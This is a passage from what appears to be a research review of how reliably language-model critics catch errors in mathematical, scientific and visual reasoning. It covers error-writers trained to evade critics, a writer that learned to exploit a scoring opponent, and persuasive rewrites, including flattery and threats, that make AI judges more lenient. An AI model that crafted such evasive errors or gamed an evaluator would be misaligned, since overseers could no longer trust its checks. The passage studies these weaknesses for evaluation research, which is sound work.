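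The list of error types more than doubled the detection rate without adding false alarms, so sensitivity (d′) improved. With the targeted prompt, the critic caught a few more omissions, but only because it became much more likely to flag any justification. It also flagged half of the intact ones, and d′ fell. The choice of prompt hardly affected detection of contradictions and inventions.

Part of the first gain may come from telling the critic what counts as an error. People often leave obvious premises unstated, and a reader who fills one in without comment is not necessarily careless. A critic given only the generic prompt might notice a missing premise and still accept the reasoning. Park and colleagues say in one place that their six-model comparison used the generic question and in another that it used the list of error types, so it is unclear which prompt produced the 30–68% range.

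Omissions also occur without editing. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the errors in unedited justifications from the same six models, and omissions were the most common kind. Two annotators reviewed a sample and agreed with 92% of GPT-5.2's classifications.

*MAMath-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether critics could find omissions and other defects in mathematics solutions. Each of 203 correct solutions was given a single defect, which was a wrong calculation in 83 solutions and a missing, swapped, repeated or redundant step in the rest, with 30 solutions for each type. The critics included reasoning models such as Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, the ordinary model GPT-4.1, and systems in which several copies of GPT-4.1 work together. Critics got credit only if they identified both the location and the type of the defect.

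Several critics caught nearly all the wrong calculations and repeated steps. Even strong critics had only moderate success with missing steps. Most scored close to zero on swapped steps, where Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking did best. No critic identified more than about a third of the redundant steps.

A swap can be hard to see because every line may still be true. Exchanging steps 0 and 1 in the running example would put the factored quadratic before the squaring that produces it, so a critic would have to notice that step 1 has nothing to follow from. (Exchanging steps 2 and 3, the two checks, would do no harm at all, which is why Wang and colleagues swapped only steps that depend on each other.)

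The near-zero scores probably exaggerate the difficulty, though. A critic that reads the quadratic first could reasonably report a missing step, since the squaring has not happened yet, but would get no credit. With only 30 solutions of each kind, each solution also counts for more than three percentage points.

### When the answer is right

Inserted errors are harder to see when they leave the final answer correct, because the critic can't catch them by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, and has to find the fault in the argument.

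Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested critics on both situations using the same solutions. They were examining CoT-Pass@k, a metric that counts an attempt as successful only if the answer is right and a critic approves the reasoning. They started with 720 solutions that reached the right answer, written by two small Qwen3.5 models with thinking switched on. The problems came from competitions and school exams in English, Turkish and Portuguese.

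A program made four altered copies of each solution. In the first, it changed a number somewhere in the middle. In the second, it removed the last quarter of the reasoning but kept the final answer. In the third, it changed only the final answer, and in the fourth, it replaced the correct answer with the same wrong number wherever it appeared. Three critics judged the original and all four copies, reasoning before each verdict, and the majority of three verdicts counted. The critics were DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and R1-distill, an 8-billion-parameter model that the metric's developers had used.

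| Version | Accepted by V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning removed | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The critics rejected solutions with a changed number about as often as unedited ones, so d′ for this error is close to zero. On all five sets of problems, their acceptance rate for these solutions was within four points of the rate for unedited ones. For a changed final answer, d′ is about 2.4 for V4-Flash and 2.5 for Qwen3.6, but only 0.7 for R1-distill.

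The critics in Mahmud's hardware test did much better, missing under 2% of the one-operator mutants, but those mutants all broke their circuits. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether later steps used the changed number. If those steps used the original value, the critic may have treated the edit as a typo in an otherwise sound argument. Similarly, the last quarter of a long solution may only have repeated work that was already complete. The near-zero d′ shows that these critics don't enforce line-by-line accuracy, but it doesn't show that they would accept an argument that depends on a false step.

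The last two rows avoid this problem, since the answer is wrong in both. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted more solutions when the answer was changed throughout than when it was changed only at the end, even though changing it throughout does more damage to the reasoning. When only the final answer is wrong, it conflicts with the reasoning above it, and a critic can find the error by comparing them. Changing the number everywhere removes the conflict. R1-distill showed the opposite pattern, but it accepted most of the wrong answers either way.

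Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that the two larger critics' verdicts depend mostly on whether the reasoning agrees with the answer. That fits Qwen3.6 better than V4-Flash, which still rejected 75% of the solutions whose reasoning agreed with a wrong answer. V4-Flash may have solved the problems itself, or noticed the false calculation where the replaced number first appears. Solving the problem would not help it find a faulty argument in a solution with the right answer.

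These critics also reject some solutions that reach the right answer. Qwen3.6 approved 94.8% of the right-answer solutions from recent models but only 61.6% of those from the older Qwen2.5 family. It evidently objected to something in the older models' reasoning, but without expert labels for those solutions, we can't tell how many objections were justified.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined natural errors in 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for difficult physics questions. Physicists and language models labeled the first false step, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the solutions, 130 were correct throughout, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24, the critical set, had a right answer despite containing an error.

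Eight critics judged the solutions under several conditions. Some were reasoning models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and others were not, such as Llama 3.3 70B. In the BLIND condition, they saw only the problem and the solution. In the CERT condition, they also saw the reference answer and were told that it was correct, but that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

Giving critics the reference answer raised their average detection rate by 30 percentage points on solutions with a wrong answer. On the critical set, where there was no wrong answer to expose, the rate fell by 8 points, from roughly 52% to 44%, though the 95% interval runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3.

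The critical set is small, and most of its errors did little harm. Eight were in exploratory work or corrected later in the solution, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the answer. The main argument failed in only two solutions. One was for a question about whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. The frequency does go down, but for a different reason. Two cases are too few to estimate how often a solution reaches the right answer through a broken argument.

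A second experiment provides stronger evidence that the supplied answer influences how critics read the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues took solutions with a wrong answer and told seven of the critics that this answer was correct. The detection rate was 66 points lower than in the CERT condition and 39 points lower than in BLIND. In 177 cases, a critic had named the exact faulty step in the BLIND condition. It accepted the solution in 98 of these cases when told the wrong answer was correct, but in only 2 when given the true answer. Stronger critics were no less susceptible. Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate fell from 84% to 27%, and that of Fable 5, the most accurate critic without a reference, fell from 83% to 19%.

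Conversely, when Yeadon and colleagues paired correct solutions with a false reference answer, false alarms rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new false alarms, the critic flagged a step in the middle of the solution rather than the conclusion. It had apparently inferred that the solution contained a mistake and then picked a step to flag.

### Finding the place

In Yeadon and colleagues' main test, giving critics the reference answer raised their average detection rate on all flawed solutions from 62% to 84%. The share of these solutions in which they named the exact first false step rose only from 26% to 38%. They also named a step after the true error more often, in 35% of flawed solutions rather than 21%, perhaps because they worked backwards from the wrong answer.

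Some of this difficulty comes from the labels. When the physicists and the language models that labeled the solutions both named a faulty step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time. On the 19 solutions where both agreed with the final label, critics named the right step considerably more often, 38% of the time without the reference answer and 63% with it.

Omissions make the right location even less clear, because a missing step has no line of its own. In the altered running example, the natural choice is step 2, which draws a conclusion without the necessary check. A critic that named step 1, because it should have led to a check, would have identified the same omission but still been marked wrong.

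In a long document, a critic must also search for the error. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors in machine-learning papers that a major conference had accepted. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to identify each paper's main claims and rewrite passages to undermine them, sometimes in several places. Human annotators examined 58 of the planted errors and judged 57 to be genuine. A critic received the whole paper and could return up to ten passages, ranked by importance. It succeeded if at least one matched a passage that the error affected.

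| Critic | Error in top choice | Error in top three | Error in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

All the critics except Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason before answering by default. Even with ten attempts, the best critic failed to locate the planted error in most papers. A critic could report a flaw but point to the wrong passage, so these results are not detection rates. The passages it ranked above the planted error could also contain real weaknesses that the original reviewers overlooked. All 713 papers in the benchmark contain a planted error, so its scores don't measure how many false alarms the critics would raise on sound papers.

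The errors were also selected to be unusually difficult. Each inserting model discarded errors that it rated too easy or that a fresh copy of itself could find, so the remaining errors are mildly adversarial in the sense used earlier. This filtering kept 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's. The other critics located GPT-5's errors less often. DeepSeek Reasoner located 39.3% of Gemini's errors and 28.3% of GPT-5's, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 located 25.0% and 15.5%. GPT-5 may write subtler errors, but its stricter filtering could also explain the difference.

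## Errors selected or trained to escape a critic

Xi and colleagues discarded the planted errors that were easiest to find. An experimenter can go further and keep only the errors that a particular critic misses, or train a model to write such errors. Whether an error is adversarial depends on how someone chose it, not on how it looks. For example, a solution to √(x + 7) = x + 1 might omit the check for extra roots. That omission is an ordinary inserted error if an expert wrote it for a benchmark, but an adversarial one if the expert picked it from twenty candidates because a critic accepted it.

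### What selection does to a detection rate

Suppose an experimenter inserts 500 easy errors and 500 hard ones. Critics A and B each detect 95% of the easy errors and 65% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. Within each group, the two critics miss errors independently of each other. Critic A misses 25 easy errors and 175 hard ones, and the experimenter publishes these 200 as a new benchmark.

| Critic | Detection rate on all 1,000 | Detection rate on the 200 |
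|---|---|---|
| A, using its original verdicts | 80% | 0% |
| A, run again, if its misses were down to chance | 80% | 69% |
| B | 80% | 69% |

Critic A's score of 0% was guaranteed, so it adds no information about A. B does somewhat worse than before because seven-eighths of the new set is hard, but it still catches more than two-thirds of the errors. If A's misses were partly luck, its score would rise on a second run. If A has a stable blind spot, its score would stay near zero, and so would B's if B had the same blind spot. Measuring how hard the benchmark's errors are therefore requires a second run of A and tests with several unrelated critics.

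This kind of selection doesn't affect the correct solutions, so the false-alarm rate stays the same and the whole drop in the detection rate looks like a loss of sensitivity. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, B's d′ would fall from 2.1 to 1.8, even though neither B nor the kind of work it reads has changed.

### Setting a writer against a critic

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, against each other. One copy, the error-writer, rewrites a correct step from a partial solution to make it wrong. The other, the critic, reads the problem, the solution so far and one last step, which may be altered or sound. It writes a short critique and a verdict, earning +1 if the verdict is right and −1 if wrong. The critic is not a reasoning model, though it first learned from critiques that a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote at length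 and a GPT-4 model condensed.

The method checks whether an altered step is wrong without human review, by having a solver continue several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong if the solver reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

Kirchner and colleagues described an earlier version of such contests, called prover-verifier games, in 2024. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, a powerful model wrote whole solutions and a weak one scored them. The aim was to make solutions easier to follow, and the models' performance suffered. The 2025 methods instead use the contest to improve the critic.

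Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, also have a model alter single steps, but their critic is a process reward model that classifies each step without writing any reasoning. Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B. A program decides whether the altered step is wrong by comparing it with the reference step, for example by checking whether the two expressions are algebraically equivalent and whether the units agree. The program also requires the altered step to stay close to the original wording.

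In *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2025) have the error-writer produce a complete solution, which counts as wrong if its final answer differs from the reference answer. One model, Qwen3-4B, plays both the error-writer and the critic under different prompts. The critic sees the reference answer and writes a report on the solution, and the reward favors short reports. A separate model, which isn't trained during the game, then uses the report to try to repair the solution. The critic gets most of its reward for correctly judging whether the solution is right and the rest for a successful repair.

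The three methods reward the error-writer differently. The values for Hide and Seek follow from its reward formula, assuming both players keep to the required format and length. In the Hide and Seek column, "catches" also means that the repair succeeds, and "accepts" also means that it fails.

| Outcome | SPC | Hide and Seek | Juneja and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work is still correct | −1 | at most 0.05 | −1 |
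| The work is wrong and the critic catches it | −1 | about 0.61 | 0 |
| The work is wrong and the critic accepts it | +1 | about 0.99 | +1 |

All three need the first row, because a writer rewarded only for the critic's approval could leave the step correct. When Chen and colleagues stopped using failed alterations as negative examples, the share of altered steps that passed their test for being wrong fell to 12.1%. With those examples, it was 33.6% by the end of training, so about two-thirds of the trained writer's alterations still failed the test.

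### How much harder the errors became

In SPC, the initial critic missed 20.6% of the initial writer's errors, 32.5% after the writer had trained for one round, and 30.3% after two. The writer therefore improved in the first round but not the second, at least against that critic. A critic that had also trained for one round missed only 13.2% of the once-trained writer's errors.

Zou and colleagues measured difficulty by having five models diagnose and repair the errors. The models failed to repair 56% of the solutions from the Hide and Seek writer. They failed on 39% when the writer had trained against a model that only scored solutions, as in a prover-verifier game, and on 27% when it had trained with no opponent. As with recovery, though, a model that failed to repair a solution may still have found the error.

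The kinds of error also changed with the opponent. Without one, the writer reasoned correctly but then gave a different final answer in 32% of its solutions. The writer that trained against a scoring model left an explicit mistake or clue in 95% of its solutions, sometimes admitting the error. About 7% of the Hide and Seek solutions had either of these flaws. Training against an opponent that only gives a score can evidently lead a writer to exploit the scoring rather than hide its mistakes.

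Juneja and colleagues show their writer's progress with examples rather than rates. One problem involves a die numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability of a 2 on the second roll. Early in training, the writer miscounted the odd faces. Later it correctly found the chance of a 2 in each case, 1/3 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but took the plain average, 1/4. Its arithmetic was right, but its method was wrong because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one. The correct answer is (1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 1/6) = 2/9.

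### What the critics gained on natural errors

A critic that improves against the model it trains with may have learned only the patterns in that model's errors. Chen and colleagues therefore tested their critic on steps that people had labeled. The steps came from PRM800K, which contains steps from GPT models, and DeltaBench, which contains long reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. Both tests used equal numbers of correct and wrong steps. The d′ values below are calculated from their rates, treating each step as a separate trial. The last row shows a reasoning-model critic of the same size.

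| Critic | PRM800K: errors detected | False alarms | d′ | DeltaBench: errors detected | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPC before the game | 74.2% | 32.2% | 1.1 | 64.0% | 54.1% | 0.3 |
| SPC after one round | 86.1% | 40.6% | 1.3 | 49.3% | 31.6% | 0.5 |
| SPC after two rounds | 76.9% | 25.2% | 1.4 | 52.8% | 31.8% | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.5% | 32.7% | 1.1 | 46.9% | 45.1% | 0.0 |

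Sensitivity improved on both sets. On DeltaBench, it improved because the trained critic flagged far fewer correct steps, even though its detection of errors fell by 11 points. That drop matters to anyone who mainly wants a critic to catch reasoning models' mistakes, unless they can lower the criterion for flagging a step after training. In the first round, detection on PRM800K rose by 12 points, but false alarms also rose by 8 points.

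On ProcessBench, the average of the accuracies on correct and wrong steps rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after the first round and to 77.7% after the second. The errors in the first round came from a writer that had learned to imitate the mistakes in PRM800K but had not yet trained against the critic. Most of the gain on ProcessBench therefore didn't require errors from a writer trained to deceive. On PRM800K, however, the second round contributed 3.0 of the 4.8 points gained.

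A stronger critic also makes the contest less useful. When Chen and colleagues set the once-trained writer against the once-trained critic, the writer rarely won, and training on the results lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. They used the weaker initial critic instead to generate the second round of errors.

Zou and colleagues report large gains, but only on solutions from their own error-writer. For instance, GPT-4o repaired 36% of these solutions using its own diagnoses and 67% using the trained critic's. When GPT-4o compared the two sets of diagnoses directly on 94 problems, it preferred the trained critic's in 30 cases and its own in 5, and called the other 59 a tie. The trained critic also sees the reference answer when it writes a diagnosis, so the diagnosis could steer the repair towards that answer without explaining the error well. These results do not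 show whether the critic would find errors that arise more naturally, or whether it would find any errors without the reference answer.

Juneja and colleagues mainly measured how much their process reward model helped solvers. Each solver wrote one step at a time and retried a step up to five times when the process reward model rejected it. They report that their model raised solver accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier process reward model, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and four solvers. However, some of the printed averages don't match the scores they summarize. For one solver, Gemma-3-27B, the five scores with the earlier model average 79.9, not the printed 72.6. Averaging the individual scores gives a gain of about 2.3 points. Solver accuracy is also only indirect evidence of how well the model detects errors. In a more direct test on human-labeled steps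 from PRM800K, Juneja and colleagues report that their model had the highest precision and recall.

Their critic still tended to miss theorems applied where their conditions do not hold. In one example, a solver had to decide whether a series converges. Its terms have size 1/√n, and their signs come in runs of three minuses, five pluses, seven minuses and so on. The solver applied a test that requires the sign to change at every term, and the critic accepted this. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their error-writer was too weak to produce many mistakes of this kind, so the critic had little chance to learn them. People who label such subtle errors can evidently make mistakes too, since the paper's own comment on the example says that the series converges conditionally. It actually diverges, because each run adds up to about 2 in absolute value and the partial sums never settle.

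### When a solver's failure is a poor label

SPC's rule assumes that a step is false if a solver never succeeds from it. The equation √(x + 7) = x + 1 shows how this can go wrong in both directions. After step 0 has squared both sides, suppose the next step squares them again:

- Step 1. Square both sides again: (x + 7)² = (x² + 2x + 1)².

This step is true but unhelpful because it leads to a fourth-degree equation. A weak solver might never reach the correct answer from there, so the rule would label the step wrong. By contrast, the sign flip described earlier, x² − x − 6 = (x − 2)(x + 3) = 0, is false but doesn't change the answer, so the rule would not label it wrong.

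Chance adds to the first problem. If a solver succeeds a quarter of the time from a sound but awkward step, all four of four attempts will fail in 32% of cases, and all sixteen of sixteen in 1%. Requiring the solver to succeed at least 75% of the time from the original step screens out problems that are too hard, but it doesn't show that the altered step is false.

Selecting the errors that a critic misses concentrates these labeling mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 altered steps are labeled as errors but 20 of them are correct, and that the critic detects 80% of real errors and flags 10% of correct steps. It will accept 196 of the 980 real errors and 18 of the 20 correct steps. Mislabeled steps therefore rise from 2% of the original set to over 8% of the steps the critic accepted. Mahmud's hardware test had the same problem, with six mislabeled modules accounting for half of the apparent misses.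 The effect is worse in a training game, which rewards the writer for finding such steps and penalizes the critic for accepting them. That could teach a critic to reject sound but unusual work. SPC's false-alarm rates ended lower than they began on both PRM800K and DeltaBench, which suggests that mislabeling did not dominate its training.

SPC leaves out false steps from which the solver recovers, so its critic is not trained on errors that leave the final answer correct. Hide and Seek has the same gap because it judges a solution only by its final answer.

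Some solvers recover from more false steps than others. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) train a model to recover by having it alternate between two roles. In one, it corrupts a short stretch of its own correct reasoning, and in the other, it continues from the corrupted text and tries to reach the right answer. At first it almost never recovers. If training succeeds, a false step that once led to failure no longer does, and SPC's rule would stop counting the same step as an error.

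Comparing a step with a reference can also mislead, because a valid step can differ from the reference one. Even a human reader can struggle to say what counts as an error. Juneja and colleagues describe a problem that asks for the value of (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1. The solver cancels x − 1 and gets 5. They count their critic's rejection of this step as a success, since canceling divides by zero, but they also call 5 the correct answer. The limit as x approaches 1 is 5, and canceling is the usual way to find it, but the expression has no value at x = 1, so 5 is wrong if the question is about the value there.

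### Planted errors in olympiad proofs

Experts can settle some of these doubts by reading each altered solution. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two annotators checked the 48 altered solutions in the Trojan-Bench benchmark, which covers the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. To create each one, the researchers started from a reference solution, chose a target grade between 0 and 7, and planted errors that would lower the score to that grade under the official-style marking scheme. Logical gaps were the most common type of error, followed by misapplied theorems.

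Ospanov and colleagues call these errors adversarial, but they chose them to match a marking scheme, not because a critic had missed them. The errors are therefore inserted errors in this report's terms, and a low score on them is not guaranteed the way critic A's was. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in the same six problems. Models agreed with the grades slightly less on the human-made set (by 0.07 on the scale described below), which suggests that the experts' errors were a little harder to grade.

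The graders had to give a mark rather than just a verdict. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 when two sets of grades are identical and 0 when they agree no better than chance. The penalty grows with the square of the difference, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. The two experts' grades had a kappa of 0.76. They matched exactly 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time.

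Each model graded the proofs in two settings, one with the reference solution and the marking scheme, and one with only the problem and the proof. The table gives average kappas for single attempts. All the graders in it reasoned before answering, except GPT-4o and the second version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Grader | With reference and marking scheme | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | 0.63 | 0.40 |
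| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, not thinking | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.04 |

No model matched the experts. Majority votes over sixteen attempts helped a little, and even MABGrader, a method Ospanov and colleagues designed to weigh the case for each possible grade, reached only 0.66. Without the reference material, the best result was 0.53. Reasoning made a large difference to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This is the clearest comparison in the table because the underlying model is the same with and without reasoning.

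The extra material helped most models, but four of the fourteen that graded in both settings, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B, agreed better with the experts when they had neither document. Ospanov and colleagues found that the smaller models often could not follow the reference solution and made things up.

The material also made some graders more generous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave over a point too many with it and about half a point too few without it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in non-thinking mode gave two points too many with it and two and a half too few without it. This may be because each flawed proof is an edited copy of the reference, so a grader that compares them finds a close match almost everywhere. The resemblance could also help a careful grader find the planted error just by looking for differences. Neither effect would apply to a proof that a model wrote in its own way.

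Ospanov and colleagues removed the reference solution and the marking scheme together, so we can't tell from their results which one mattered. The 48 proofs are also variations on only six problems, about eight for each, so a model that is good at one problem gains on several proofs at once. With a sample like this, the gap of 0.1 between the best model and the experts is not very secure. Kappa also mixes two abilities, since a grader that finds the error but deducts the wrong number of points can score as badly as one that misses it. Only six of the proofs appear to contain no planted error, which is too few for a useful false-alarm rate.

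## Plausible explanations and persuasive wording

The adversarial methods in the previous section mostly change the error itself. A writer can also keep the error and make the text that presents it more fluent, plausible or persuasive. Fluent text reads smoothly or has a high probability under a language model. Plausible here means that the text gives specific reasons for its claim, whether or not they are sound. Persuasive text uses rhetoric that adds nothing to the reasons, such as flattery or an appeal to authority.

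Steps 0 and 1 of the running example reduce √(x + 7) = x + 1 to x = 2 or x = −3. The faulty version then simply reports both roots as solutions. Here are three ways to dress up the same mistake:

- Fluent: "Having found both roots of the quadratic, we conclude that the equation has the solutions x = 2 and x = −3."
- Plausible: "Squaring is reversible here because x + 7 is positive at both roots, so the solutions are x = 2 and x = −3."
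- Persuasive: "As any expert will recognize, the solutions are x = 2 and x = −3."

The reason given in the plausible version is partly true. The value of x + 7 is 9 at one root and 4 at the other, so both square roots exist. But squaring is reversible only where the two sides have the same sign, and at x = −3 the left side is 2 and the right side is −2. A critic that checks only the sign of x + 7 will accept the step. But the explanation also mentions reversibility, which the bare version left out, so it could prompt a critic to check whether the squaring can be reversed. Whether an explanation hides or exposes an error therefore has to be measured.

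For a matched comparison, the correct solution needs a reason too, such as "Squaring is not reversible at x = −3 because x + 1 is negative there, so the only solution is x = 2."

### Fixed answers with different explanations

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, ran this kind of matched comparison on visual question answering rather than stepwise mathematics. In their benchmark, JUPE, a critic is given an image, a question and a proposed answer, and picks one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The questions concern medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that are not there. The main set has 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. GPT-5.4 mini produced all of them in attempts to answer correctly, so the errors occurred naturally.

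Each answer stays the same while the explanation changes. The plain explanation is a short justification that GPT-5.4 mini wrote after answering. The chain-of-thought explanation is the reasoning it wrote along with the answer. For the persuasive versions, the model rewrote that reasoning with each of 41 techniques, including flattery, threats and appeals to experts. The two controls are generic filler that mentions no details of the image and a genuine explanation from a different question in the same field.

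The table shows averages over the 14 critics, which were six proprietary models and eight open ones with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They had very little opportunity to reason, since Cai and colleagues used each proprietary model's lowest reasoning setting and asked every critic for a single letter. The last column reverses the sign of Cai and colleagues' criterion so that, as elsewhere, a rise in c means that critics object less readily.

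| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | +0.04 | +0.39 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | +0.09 | +0.45 |
| Persuasive explanation | 29.9% | 12.6% | +0.06 | +0.39 |
| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Explanation of another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.05 | −0.95 |

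Critics' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.7 percentage points with a plain explanation, 13.8 with a chain of thought and 12.5 with a persuasive explanation. Their rejection rate for correct answers also fell by about 11 points in each case. Critics therefore became clearly more inclined to accept answers (a shift in criterion), with no clear change in how well they told wrong answers from correct ones (sensitivity, or d′). The confidence intervals for the change in d′ are wide (from −0.16 to +0.26 for plain explanations), so sensitivity may still have risen or fallen modestly.

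Overall accuracy reflects little of this shift, falling only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. In a pipeline where nine answers in ten are correct, the same shift would reduce the total number of mistakes, because the critics would reject far fewer good answers. The shift is harmful when a critic is used mainly to catch errors.

These critics' average rates without an explanation give a d′ of only about 0.5, so explanations may have left sensitivity unchanged only because it had little room to fall. A second test makes that less likely. Cai and colleagues had 12 of the critics judge answers about objects in everyday scenes, with one correct and one wrong answer to each of 120 questions. Plain explanations lowered rejections of wrong answers from 73.0% to 57.5% and of correct ones from 13.7% to 4.0%. From those averages, d′ rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 and c from about 0.2 to 0.8, so even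 critics that could tell right from wrong fairly well became more lenient.

The explanations also overturned confident verdicts. A critic accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" when they came with a plausible explanation. It accepted 10% when they came with generic filler, which suggests how often verdicts change for no good reason.

Knowing the correct answer gives a critic some protection against persuasive wrong ones. Cai and colleagues selected 70 easy questions and had GPT-5.4 mini invent a wrong answer to each. When asked directly, the critics answered 93.2% of these questions correctly. They rejected 84% of the invented answers when these came without an explanation and 77% when they came with a persuasive one. The set contains no correct answers, so it can't show whether the critics' sensitivity or their criterion changed.

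### Reasons, fluency and rhetoric

The two controls help separate the effect of fluency from that of plausibility. Perplexity, a common measure of fluency, is lower for text that a language model can predict more easily. Under GPT-2, the generic filler had a perplexity of 32, compared with 45 for plain explanations, 53 for chains of thought and about 60 for persuasive explanations. The filler was the most predictable text, yet it made critics slightly stricter, which suggests that predictability alone isn't enough to make critics more accepting.

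Human raters, however, found the filler the least readable of the texts they saw, at 3.2 on a five-point scale, despite its low perplexity. The explanations borrowed from other questions are a better control for readability. Their perplexity was 53, the same as for ordinary chains of thought, and people rated their readability at 4.1, but they made critics much stricter. This may be partly because a text about the wrong chart gives the critic a reason to object, in addition to not supporting the answer. Together, the controls show that neither predictability nor readability is enough to persuade critics, but they don't show how much fluency adds when the reasons are relevant.

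Techniques that relied more on rhetoric were not measurably better at stopping critics from rejecting wrong answers. Three language models rated how much each of the 41 techniques relied on rhetoric, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.00 with the drop in rejections. Threats, rated the most rhetorical, lowered rejections by 15.2 points, while packing in information, rated the least rhetorical, lowered them by 14.4. The most effective techniques also differed between critics.

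This result is narrower than it might seem, because every persuasive version kept the reasons from the original chain of thought. The experiment therefore didn't test rhetoric that replaces reasons. The average ratings also ranged only from about 1.8 to 3.0 out of 5, so none of the techniques produced extremely rhetorical text.

Another result complicates the idea that critics respond to how strongly a text supports the answer. A model trained to judge whether one text implies another gave plain explanations a support score of 0.70 and chains of thought 0.49, yet the chains of thought lowered rejections by at least as much. Some specific support seems to matter, but support beyond that did not increase acceptance.

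It is uncertain how much of this applies to worked mathematics. In JUPE, the critic has to compare the explanation's claims with an image. In a written solution, the critic examines the explanation itself and can test a false reason by calculation. Cai and colleagues came closer to mathematics in one variation, which merged the answer and explanation into one continuous response, as in a worked solution. Explanations then raised six open critics' ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points out of 100, compared with about 14 points when the two were shown separately. Ratings of correct answers also rose more in the merged format.

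### Critics that resisted, and attempts to help the others

The averages in the JUPE table combine critics with very different results. The eight open models rejected wrong answers about 20 points less often when they saw an explanation. Four of the six proprietary models rejected them 4 to 13 points less often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected them more often.

Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%. Its criterion moved about 0.1 towards objecting for both plausible explanations and generic filler, so the content of the explanation made hardly any difference. Without an explanation, it was the best of the 14 models at telling wrong answers from correct ones, with a d′ of about 1.6. It was also the only model whose lowest thinking setting was "low". The lowest setting was "minimal" for the other Gemini models and no thinking for the GPT models. This fits the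 idea that reasoning protects a critic, but because the evidence comes from a single model, its general ability could explain the result equally well.

GPT-5.6 Luna went from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%, and became better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. Its d′ rose by 0.50 with plain explanations and by 0.29 with filler, so part of the gain did not come from the reasons in the explanations. On the everyday scenes, it behaved more like the other critics and rejected fewer answers, both wrong and correct.

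Cai and colleagues also asked the six open critics to reason step by step before giving a verdict. None of the six is a reasoning-model critic, so this tests only prompted reasoning. With the four-verdict scale converted to a score out of 100, explanations raised the scores of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points when the critics reasoned first, compared with 14 when they didn't. But reasoning also raised the average score of wrong answers without an explanation, from 55.5 to 61.9. Wrong answers with a plain explanation therefore scored about 73 with reasoning and 70 without.

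Five one-sentence additions to the prompt had mixed effects on ten of the critics. Telling them to be conservative about accepting answers raised the share of persuasively explained wrong answers they rejected from 24.4% to 30.4%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. These two instructions also raised false alarms from 11.3% to 14.3% and 13.3%, respectively. Calculated from these averages, d′ stays near 0.5, while c falls from about 0.95 to 0.8 and 0.9, respectively. When the critics saw no explanation, c was 0.5, so the instructions undid only part of the shift toward accepting answers.

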